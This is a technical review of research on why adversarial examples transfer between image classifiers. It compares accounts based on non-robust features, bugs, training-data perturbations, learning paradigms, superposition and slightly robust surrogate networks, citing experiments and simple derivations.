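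Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn from robust features in the relabelled pictures. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each label. Because these features are linear, he could prove their robustness by calculation instead of relying on an attack. He then trained a linear classifier on only these ten features of the relabelled pictures. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling, compared with 10% by chance.

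Goh compares the 23.5% with an original accuracy of 88%, but that looks like the restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. If one can simply subtract the 10% expected from guessing, leaked robust features could account for about a quarter of the gain over chance. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since a deep robust network might extract more. In a control by Ilyas and colleagues, random relabelling with perturbations from a robust model still gave 25.2%, which also suggests leakage.

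Goh found no leakage with fixed relabelling, and he concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the resulting accuracy. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3%.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse experiment and tried to build a training set with only robust features. For each original picture, they took another picture at random and altered it until a robust model's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered picture the original's label. A network given only ordinary training on these altered pictures had 85.4% accuracy on clean test pictures and 48.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the unaltered data gave 4.5% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 82.5%. The choice of training pictures alone can therefore make a network much less vulnerable.

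This half of the evidence has held up less well. Crawford and colleagues tested such a network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a stronger attack whose perturbations can reach an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. Its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features.

### From useful features to shared ones

Non-robust features belong to the data, so Ilyas and colleagues expect networks trained on independent samples of the same data to learn similar ones. On this account, adversarial examples transfer because a perturbation that reverses a feature in one network also reverses it in any other network that uses the feature similarly.

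The relabelling experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a new network can learn the patterns the attack exploits when the training data strongly favour them. A network trained on ordinary pictures has many other patterns available and might classify well without these. Engstrom and colleagues concede that a model won't necessarily learn every useful feature, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn some of these features.

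The toy task shows how much depends on this. Tsipras and colleagues used it to explain transfer by assuming that every standard classifier relies on the weak coordinates in general. Suppose instead that each model averages 10,000 of the 20,000, and that a fraction s of the second model's coordinates are also used by the first. The attacker knows only the first model and shifts its coordinates by −0.06y. In the second model, the shared coordinates now have mean −0.03y and the rest still have mean 0.03y. Its average has mean

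$$(1-s)(0.03y) + s(-0.03y) = 0.03y\,(1-2s)$$

and the standard deviation is still 0.01, so its accuracy is Φ(3(1 − 2s)). The last column below repeats the calculation for a shift of −0.12y, which gives Φ(3(1 − 4s)).

| Fraction shared, s | Second model's accuracy, shift of 0.06 | Second model's accuracy, shift of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| 0.25 | 93.3% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.13% |
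| 0.75 | 6.7% | below 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.13% | below 0.01% |

Two models with randomly chosen coordinates would share about half of them, and the smaller attack would reduce the second model's accuracy to chance. If they share a quarter, the same attack causes an error rate of only 6.7%, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the models share almost nothing. Doubling the attack budget raises the error rate to 50%, even though the overlap is still a quarter. A transfer rate is therefore a poor measure of overlap unless one also knows how far the attack pushed the shared features.

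Each coordinate tracks y on ordinary inputs, and two models that share all of them have converged on the same predictive feature. Yet in each of these cases an attacker can drive that feature to a value typical of the opposite label without changing y. In this task, at least, convergence on a feature does not make it safe to optimize, because both models will make the same mistake. The toy task assumes that someone can move the coordinates without changing y. For photographs, the evidence for this is that people still see a dog after the attack.

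Ilyas and colleagues tested the link between learning and transfer with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed relabelling made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on untouched pictures. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were fooled more often. The relationship held for targeted transfer as well, so it can't be due only to perturbations that damage the pictures. The adversarial examples in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) also fit the relationship, since they neither transfer nor help a new network to learn.

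The comparison covers only five architectures, and it does not show why an architecture scores high on both measures. It may have learned the same features as the ResNet-50 because they are the most useful ones in the data. Or it may process images much as a ResNet-50 does, which would make the same patterns easy for it to learn. The features would be shared in either case, but only the first explanation gives a reason to expect them in very different kinds of model.

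### Perturbations that carry less of the shared signal

Successful perturbations differ in how much they draw on shared features. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a network give the attacker's label to a large share of pictures, whereas an ordinary attack computes a new pattern for each picture. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared the two on ten groups of ImageNet photographs in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. When magnified, the universal patterns contain recognizable bird heads or the outlines of cars, while ordinary perturbations look meaningless. Universal patterns also keep some of their effect when shifted across the picture, but ordinary ones do no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

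Although people can recognize the patterns in universal perturbations, Park and colleagues found that these perturbations transferred less than image-specific ones to both networks they tested. They made both kinds of perturbation on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a second ResNet-18 with a new random seed and on a VGG16. They kept only pictures that had fooled the first network and counted only answers with the target label.

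Park and colleagues also repeated the random relabelling experiment with ordinary and universal perturbations. New networks reached 74.5% accuracy after training on the ordinary ones and 23.2% after training on the universal ones, with chance at 10%. Accuracy fell quickly as each pattern had to work on more pictures, from 57.1% for patterns computed on pairs to 34.3% for groups of 16 and 21.8% for groups of 32. Spreading the perturbation budget thinly doesn't explain this drop, because ordinary perturbations with half the budget still gave 76.6%.

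Leakage is a more serious worry when accuracy is this low. With an ℓ∞ budget, random relabelling gave 26.5% accuracy and fixed relabelling 19.1%, so some but not all of the signal was leaked. Park and colleagues then took several networks already trained on ordinary or adversarial data and fitted a linear classifier on each network's last hidden layer, using the universally perturbed pictures and their random labels.

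| Source of the features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The attacked ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Another ResNet-18, new seed | 35.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.4% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 22.3% |

The second ResNet-18 did almost as well as the attacked one, so it had probably learned most of the features involved. Yet universal perturbations transferred much less to a network of this kind. This may be partly because a universal pattern can't adapt to each image and has a weaker effect on each one. It may be only just strong enough to change the first network's answer, and in the toy task, a smaller shift would lower the transfer rate even if the overlap stayed the same. Park and colleagues treat transfer as a proxy for shared non-robust features, and here the proxy may exaggerate the difference.

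Crawford and colleagues use transfer to sort individual adversarial examples. For each attacked network, they train four more copies that differ only in the random seed, and compare the copies' average output on the original picture with their average output on the perturbed one. They divide this difference by the typical difference in output between clean pictures with the two labels concerned. A score near 1 means that the perturbation affects the copies' output about as much as a change of class does, while a score near 0 means that it exploits something peculiar to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

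For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the adversarial examples that succeeded at the smallest perturbation budgets were bugs. Above a certain budget, most successful examples used non-robust features, perhaps because the patterns that predict labels have the most influence on the gradients the attack follows. This fits the earlier MNIST result that perturbations just large enough to fool the first network rarely fooled others, while enlarged versions did transfer.

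The score itself measures transfer, so it can't independently show that transfer comes from useful features. As a separate check, Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial pictures with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label about 95% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label about 86% of the time, so they seem to depend on something far more accidental. But a pattern that only ResNet-50s learn from CIFAR-10 would still get a high score.

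## Rival explanations of what the models share

When an adversarial example transfers, two networks respond alike to the same small change. Both may have learned a non-robust feature common to photographs in general. Alternatively, they may respond alike because they trained on the same pictures or for the same kind of objective, or because they represented their features in too few dimensions in the same way. Whether the perturbation changed a feature the networks share depends on which explanation is correct.

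### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran tried to build adversarial examples that contained no useful features. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Any other network that associates blue with planes will also respond to that change. Nakkiran wanted to cancel this shared part of the gradient and keep the part specific to the attacked network.

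He trained a ResNet18, f, on CIFAR-10, and ten more ResNet18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from new random weights. For a picture x with correct label y and target label t, he minimized

$$L(f,\,x,\,t)\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x,\,y)$$

This pulls f towards the target label while keeping the other ten networks on the correct label. He then tested the pictures on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not among the ten, and counted only answers with the target label.

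| Attack | Budget | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | ℓ2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

An attacker can fool a network almost every time using changes to the input that a second network of the same design, trained on the same images, would not respond to.

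Nakkiran also repeated the fixed relabelling experiment. New networks trained on his ℓ∞ examples gave the correct label to 2.5% of ordinary test pictures and the next label on the list to 75.9%. They had learned nothing useful except from the visible objects. With ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

His perturbations may still contain features. Like the earlier attack designed not to transfer, the method may work partly by reinforcing the correct label, so a perturbed picture of a dog may contain extra dog features. A new network trained to give such pictures the next label would get much the same scores. The experiment shows that the perturbations contain no useful features of the *target* label, which is enough to count them as bugs here.

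Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran made a data set of all-black and all-white images, with slight noise in every pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. Changes of up to 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on nearly every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the mislabelled images.

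Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and noted that earlier papers had already proved that overfitting can produce them. They argue that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples, because standard attacks also flip features that predict labels. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for the link between transfer and learning.

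Engstrom and colleagues' reply is less secure on one point. They argue that if ordinary attacks leaked only a little of the non-robust features, new networks would still mostly follow the visible objects, whereas in their experiment the networks followed the perturbations more. In Nakkiran's replication, networks followed the perturbations more than the objects with the ℓ2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%) but less with the ℓ∞ budget, where the 23.7% for the perturbations was still well above chance. Which signal a new network follows more seems to depend on the attack and the network.

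Nakkiran concludes that standard attacks find features and that bugs are also abundant. Pure bugs don't transfer because models have nothing in common that would produce them, so a perturbation that does transfer needs another explanation.

### What a perturbation records about the training data

The theory of perturbation learning gives one answer to what the networks share, namely their training pictures. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* considers a network with one hidden layer and two labels, +1 and −1. If the training pictures are nearly orthogonal and training runs long enough, the network's answer is the sign of a linear function:

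$$F(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle$$

Each training picture x_n votes for its own label y_n, in proportion to its similarity to the new picture z and a positive weight a_n. The gradient of F is the vector v = Σ a_n y_n x_n, so the best perturbation of picture n towards a label t_n, with an ℓ2 budget of ε, is

$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of every training picture, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, although it looks like noise.

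Now train a second network on the perturbed pictures with the labels t_n. If they are still nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies, and each picture contributes t_n(x_n + η_n). Since t_n² = 1, the product t_nη_n equals εv/‖v‖ for every picture, whatever its label. With b_n for the new weights, the second network's answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n b_n\, t_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n b_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|v\|}$$

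The sum on the left comes from the visible pictures and their wrong labels. The term on the right is the first network's own decision function. If the labels are random, the contributions from the visible pictures largely cancel, while those from the perturbations add up. For a test picture that weakly resembles all the training pictures, the perturbations contribute more than the visible pictures by a factor that grows at least as fast as √N. This does not hold for test pictures that strongly resemble a few training pictures.

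Fixed relabelling is harder to explain because the wrong labels are systematic and don't cancel out. The paper handles the two-label version only by adding an assumption, based on experiments, that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. Its theory is therefore weakest for fixed relabelling, the experiment that gives the cleanest evidence.

Kumano and colleagues drop the orthogonality condition and allow perturbations of any size, but they assume a very wide network whose weights barely change during training. The perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of training pictures. Their proof requires a width that grows with the square of the number of input values, although about 100 hidden units were enough in their experiments on artificial data.

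A weighted sum of training pictures mixes what is typical of a class with the accidents of one sample. Suppose each picture is yμ plus independent noise of variance 1 in each of d values, where μ is the real difference between the classes. Two networks trained on separate samples of N pictures, with equal weights, then have attack directions whose cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{N\|\mu\|^2}{N\|\mu\|^2+d}$$

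With d = 3,000 and ‖μ‖² = 0.1, the similarity is 0.25 for 10,000 pictures, 0.5 for 30,000 and 0.9 for 270,000. Two networks trained on the *same* sample would have a similarity of 1 at every sample size. This fits the early MNIST experiments, where training on the same digits helped transfer more than using the same network design.

On this account, a perturbation that transfers between networks trained on separate data has changed something common to the whole class. Almost all networks in the transfer literature share their training data, so part of the transfer between them may come from features specific to that sample.

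### Shortcuts of one training paradigm

Even with separate data, two image classifiers have both learned to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* asks whether non-robust features are still useful when the training objective changes. It compares supervised training, which uses labels, with three paradigms that don't:

- Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures.
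- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the training procedure has added.

The researchers made a robust version of each data set using Ilyas and colleagues' method. They made a non-robust version in the same way, but with an ordinary classifier instead of the robust one and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then trained an encoder on each version under each paradigm, fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's output, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. Relative usefulness is this accuracy divided by the accuracy achieved under the same paradigm by training on ordinary images.

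| Data set and paradigm | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four paradigms | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning paradigm, more like a backdoor (a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training data to trigger a label) than like real features. The comparison goes too far, because the relabelling experiments showed that non-robust patterns, unlike planted ones, occur in ordinary pictures and predict the label, at least for a network that detects them.

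The low scores may also reflect how the researchers extracted the features. In the non-robust pictures, the visible content is unrelated to the assigned label, and the pattern that predicts the label is very faint. A network trained to fill in missing patches can ignore this pattern with almost no increase in error. Supervised training rewards a network for finding it, because nothing else predicts the label. An encoder trained on ordinary pictures might pick up the same pattern along with the objects it accompanies.

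The paper's transfer experiment is better evidence because its encoders learned from ordinary pictures. The researchers added a linear classifier to each encoder and attacked the combination. In this comparison, the learning paradigm affected transfer much more than the architecture did. Adversarial examples transferred readily between three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3), but poorly between paradigms, even when the supervised and contrastive models both used a ResNet.

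Even this gap depends partly on the attack. In another test, the researchers made adversarial examples by raising the contrastive loss and measured how much these examples worsened classification on CIFAR-10.

| What the attack optimizes | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5% |
| Full contrastive loss, with its usual extra layers and random image changes | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss without either | 59.8% |
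| Distance between the encoder's outputs for the clean and changed picture | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

A simpler objective closes more than half of the gap between the full contrastive attack and a direct attack on classification, so the paper calls the distinction between paradigms "not absolute". The researchers used AutoAttack for their attacks, and it was the less transferable of the two attacks in the deepfake study.

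In an appendix, the researchers did the reverse and extracted non-robust features from the three paradigms that don't use labels. They started from random noise and optimized it against each model's own objective. The table gives the accuracy of new models trained on the optimized noise, where guessing would score 10%.

| Features extracted from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image | Diffusion |
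|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked image model | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each kind of feature was most useful to the paradigm it came from, except that features from the masked image model helped contrastive learning almost as much as they helped masked image modelling. When the researchers started from random pictures instead of noise, that exception disappeared, and contrastive accuracy fell to 9.3%. Whether two paradigms seem to share a feature can therefore depend on the starting point alone.

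These results narrow the claim that models share non-robust features. The evidence is good for supervised classifiers but weak for models trained with other objectives. It is hard to say how weak, because every measurement so far mixes the features with the method used to extract them. A perturbation that transfers between two supervised networks still changes a feature common to both, but both may have learned that feature because they were trained on labels.

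The robust version of CIFAR-10 kept at least 79% of its usefulness in all four paradigms, but training on it did not make encoders robust in every paradigm. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, their accuracy in the worst paradigm was 0.23%, or 1.16% if the robust pictures came from a contrastive model. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack moved the features that were useful in all the paradigms or other features the encoders had learned.

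### Superposition

Interpretability researchers often describe a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network stores more features than that, so some directions overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. For example, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 label scores from 512 dimensions. Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs and the interference stays small, but an attacker can combine many small activations so that they add up.

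Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work out which changes do this best in a simple linear network. In the simplest case, each input x_i holds the evidence for class i, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The hidden layer is h = Σ x_i v_i, where v_i is the direction for class i, and the network reads the score for class c along the same direction, as v_c · h. A change δ to the inputs raises the lead of class k over class j by

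$$\sum_i \delta_i\; v_i\cdot(v_k - v_j)$$

For a given ℓ2 length of δ, the lead rises most when each δ_i is proportional to v_i · (v_k − v_j).

Suppose a second network has the same directions rotated by a matrix Q. A rotation satisfies QᵀQ = I, so

$$(Qv_i)\cdot(Qv_k-Qv_j)=v_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(v_k-v_j)=v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j)$$

The best attack depends only on the dot products between directions, which a rotation preserves. The two networks therefore have the same attack directions in input space, even if no hidden unit represents the same thing in both.

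In a small example with two dimensions, five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, in order from 1 to 5. The input's strongest evidence is for class 1, and the attack below is meant to make the model predict class 2.

| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.14 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
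| 3 | 0.30 | +0.22 | 0.52 | −0.57 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.34 |

The network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has by far the most evidence. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are connected to the mistake only because their directions overlap with those of classes 1 and 2.

Rotating the circle changes none of these numbers. Now suppose another network arranges the classes in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. It recognizes an input with evidence for one class just as well, but the same attack leaves all five of its scores unchanged because the interference cancels.

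Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which inputs tended to be active together in training. They compared 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds in each of three conditions.

| Inputs active together in training | Arrangement of features across seeds | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours around a ring of classes | Nearly the same, up to rotation | 98% |
| Fixed pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
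| None in particular | Highly variable | 5% |

They counted an attack as successful only if the correct class, recomputed from the changed inputs, was still the original one, which is an unusually strict standard for this field. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

The evidence from images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the label scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how much each attack would push towards uninvolved classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of that decline is probably due to geometry, since in two dimensions any shift that favours one class over another must point roughly along the predicted direction. Networks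 trained from different seeds had similar overlaps, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. This similarity would favour transfer, but the transfer rates of 98%, 33% and 5% come from the artificial task.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them per dimension, which mostly made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They explain that adversarial examples transfer because networks tend to overlap features that seldom occur together, which would lead separate networks to overlap the same ones.

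Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations with a few active features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, adversarial examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, though examples from a one-step attack activated hardly more than clean images did. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the better reconstruction, but the non-robust features account could also explain it. On that account, a robust network has learned to ignore many features, which leaves fewer for the autoencoder to represent.

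If superposition explains the transfer, the networks share an arrangement of features, and the perturbation exploits the overlaps between those features. The score for class 2 is a feature common to both networks. The attack raises it in both, mostly through evidence for other properties, while the property that the score tracks barely changes. Networks that share an arrangement therefore also share spurious inputs to their features.

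### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Rotation has the opposite effect on attacks that change a network's internal activations instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function. One computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is the vector that reads out the answer. The other uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks' outputs.

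An attacker who adds δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first has mean 0 and variance 1/H. With 512 dimensions, the second network's output typically moves about 3.5% as much as the first's, and is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one.

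The two derivations allow representations to differ between networks in different ways. In Gupta and colleagues' derivation, the readout can compensate for a stretched representation, so the network still computes the same function. In Stevinson and colleagues' derivation, the network uses the same direction to store a feature and to read it, so stretching would change the dot products, and only rotations and reflections preserve them.

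Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They optimized a single perturbation to make some of the networks assign a chosen label to 20 pictures of one class, applying it either to the pictures or to the activations at one of four layers. Picture perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the networks left out of the optimization. Activation perturbations worked on the networks used in the optimization but mostly failed on the others, apart from occasional transfer at the earliest layer. Making the activation perturbations stronger increased their success only on the networks used in the optimization.

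The image result is weak evidence about non-robust features because the perturbations may have been large enough to draw visible traces of the target class. The perturbation budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0, and if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, even the smallest budget is about 64/255. The contrast with the activation result still shows that ten networks can respond similarly to images without storing anything in the same place.

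The transfer of adversarial inputs between two networks is thus evidence that they compute similar functions in the region the attack explores, but not that they use the same neurons or directions. This limit matters little if a feature is a function from inputs to a number, since rotating its representation doesn't change the function. But networks that give similar answers on ordinary images may still respond differently to slightly perturbed ones, as Nakkiran's ResNet18s did within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

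### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Bugs and non-robust features coexist in the same networks, and which of them an adversarial example exploits depends on the attack. The theory of perturbation learning describes how perturbations come to contain the useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues detected.

Superposition overlaps with the non-robust features account almost by definition. In the five-class example, the lead of class 2 over class 1 predicts the correct answer on ordinary inputs, and a small change reverses it, so it is a useful non-robust feature. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data. Here the robust feature is the evidence, and its counterpart is the score that a crowded network computes from it. Superposition may also explain the relabelling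 results. In the example, attacks towards class 2 raise the average evidence for class 2, taken over the original classes, more than for any other class, so a new network could learn the right association from them.

The accounts conflict only if one of them is treated as the whole explanation. Superposition can't be the only cause, because the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues produces vulnerability in a model with a single feature, which has nothing to overlap with. Non-robust patterns in the data can't be the only cause either, given the black and white images and the networks that lost their vulnerability when they had enough dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* contradicts Ilyas and colleagues mainly on what should count as "real". They also differ on the factual question of how far the features extend beyond supervised training.

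The accounts differ on what would stop an attack from transferring. Training the models on separate data should remove quirks they share from a common sample, changing the objective should remove shortcuts that come from the training paradigm, and arranging features differently should remove shared interference. A pattern that really predicts the label in ordinary photographs could survive all three changes, and a small perturbation could still reverse it.

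## Features shared by robust models and by people

Up to a point, adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than examples made on ordinary ones. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore non-robust features, so these networks would be poor surrogates if adversarial examples transferred only through such features.

### Whiskers and cats

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, describe three kinds of feature that an image classifier might learn. Type A features are robust and respond to large patterns that people recognize, such as the shape of a cat. Type B features are non-robust but respond to small pieces of those same patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. Type C features are also non-robust but respond to artefacts of the data set that predict the label and have no connection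 with the visible animal.

The relabelling experiments showed that non-robust features predict labels in ordinary photographs, which is true of both Type B and Type C. The difference between the two types matters for convergence because any system that learns about cats might pick up on whiskers, while only systems trained on a particular photo collection would learn an artefact of it.

To look for Type B features, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled pictures so that the networks would learn mostly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures in which only robust features were supposed to be useful. They made the test pictures with Ilyas and colleagues' method, which alters a picture until a robust network responds to it much as it does to a different one. Type C features should not help on these pictures, but Type B features might, because adding the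 large pattern also adds its small parts.

| Training data | Ordinary test pictures | Pictures made with robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random relabelling | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed relabelling | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |
| Nine animal groups, random relabelling | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Nine animal groups, fixed relabelling | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover robust networks with four different training budgets. Chance is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for the animals. The rows for fixed relabelling are more informative because random relabelling leaks robust features. In those rows, the CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance and the animal result is about twice chance.

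Springer and colleagues argue that only Type B features can explain accuracy above chance in this test. This holds only if the altered pictures contain no other useful features. Crawford and colleagues later found non-robust features in pictures made by the same method, so a few Type C features may have remained. Type B features probably exist, but this experiment doesn't show how common they are.

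### A little robustness in the surrogate

Springer and colleagues also used robust networks as surrogates. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ2 training budgets, attacked each with a budget of 2, and tested the resulting images on ordinary networks with other architectures. Targeted examples from an ordinary surrogate mostly failed to transfer. As the training budget increased, the success rate rose steeply, peaked at a budget of about 1/16, and then fell. Untargeted transfer followed the same pattern but improved only slightly.

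The same three researchers ran a larger version of the experiment on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They perturbed 1,000 photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel value, using ResNet-50 surrogates that differed in the ℓ2 perturbation budget used in training. The table gives the share of photographs that received the attacker's target label.

| Held-out network | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
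|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The average rates across all eight convolutional networks in the study are 43%, 73% and 57%. Attacks on the transformers succeed most often with a somewhat more robust surrogate. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels. Attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made it predict the chosen label, but attacks from a robust one did so about a quarter of the time. This is some evidence of features shared by two training paradigms, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* had trouble finding with ordinary surrogates.

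The researchers suggest that slight robustness makes a network rely on features that overlap with those of many other networks. As the training budget grows, the surrogate stops using non-robust features that ordinary networks still use, so its attacks no longer change them. The results on robust held-out networks fit this explanation. When the held-out network was trained with a budget of 3, examples from ordinary surrogates didn't transfer at all, and transfer success increased with the surrogate's robustness.

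Ordinary surrogates can still be useful, though. The figures above come from an attack that directly raises the target label's raw score. With the more common cross-entropy loss, attacks from the ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 4.6% to 40.5% on the convolutional networks. The newer L2T attack, which also used an ordinary ResNet-50, did far better. So the ordinary network must have learned features that the others share, and simpler attacks seem to use much of their budget on something else. L2T's image transformations may filter out the more delicate patterns, much as slight adversarial training does.

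A change of label could come from a few fragile features, so the researchers also tested whether a perturbation transfers a whole pattern of activity to the held-out network. They again altered one photograph until the surrogate responded to it much as it did to a second photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the held-out network's responses to the altered photograph and the second one. For VGG16, the average was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with one trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained with a budget of 5. For the vision transformer, the corresponding averages were 0.07, about 0.21, and 0.09.

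They conclude that two ordinary networks may share few features even when adversarial examples transfer between them, while a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested. Similarity levels are hard to compare across networks, since some networks may respond fairly similarly to any two photographs. Changes in similarity within each network are better evidence.

### Removing features that merely occur together

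Two networks can respond similarly to ordinary photographs while using different features. Suppose one network detects dogs by their ears and another by their fur. Nearly every photograph of a dog shows both, so the networks appear identical until they are tested on a picture with ears but no fur.

Jones, Springer and colleagues built a test on this idea in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). For a network f and a target picture x, they take a seed picture s of something else and change it by gradient descent to minimize

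$$\frac{\|f(s)-f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

Here f(x) is the network's response in its last hidden layer. The result, called an inverted image, produces nearly the same response as x but should contain only the features of x that f uses. Inverting an image of a dog for the first network would add ears to a photograph of, say, a car. The second network would detect no fur, so it would respond as it does to a car.

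To compare two networks, the researchers run the same N pictures through both. Each network's responses form a matrix with one row per picture and one column per neuron, R for one network and R′ for the other. After shifting every column to have mean 0, they compute a score called linear centered kernel alignment:

$$\text{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

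The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or rescaling either network's responses doesn't change it, so it can detect shared features even if the two networks store them in different neurons.

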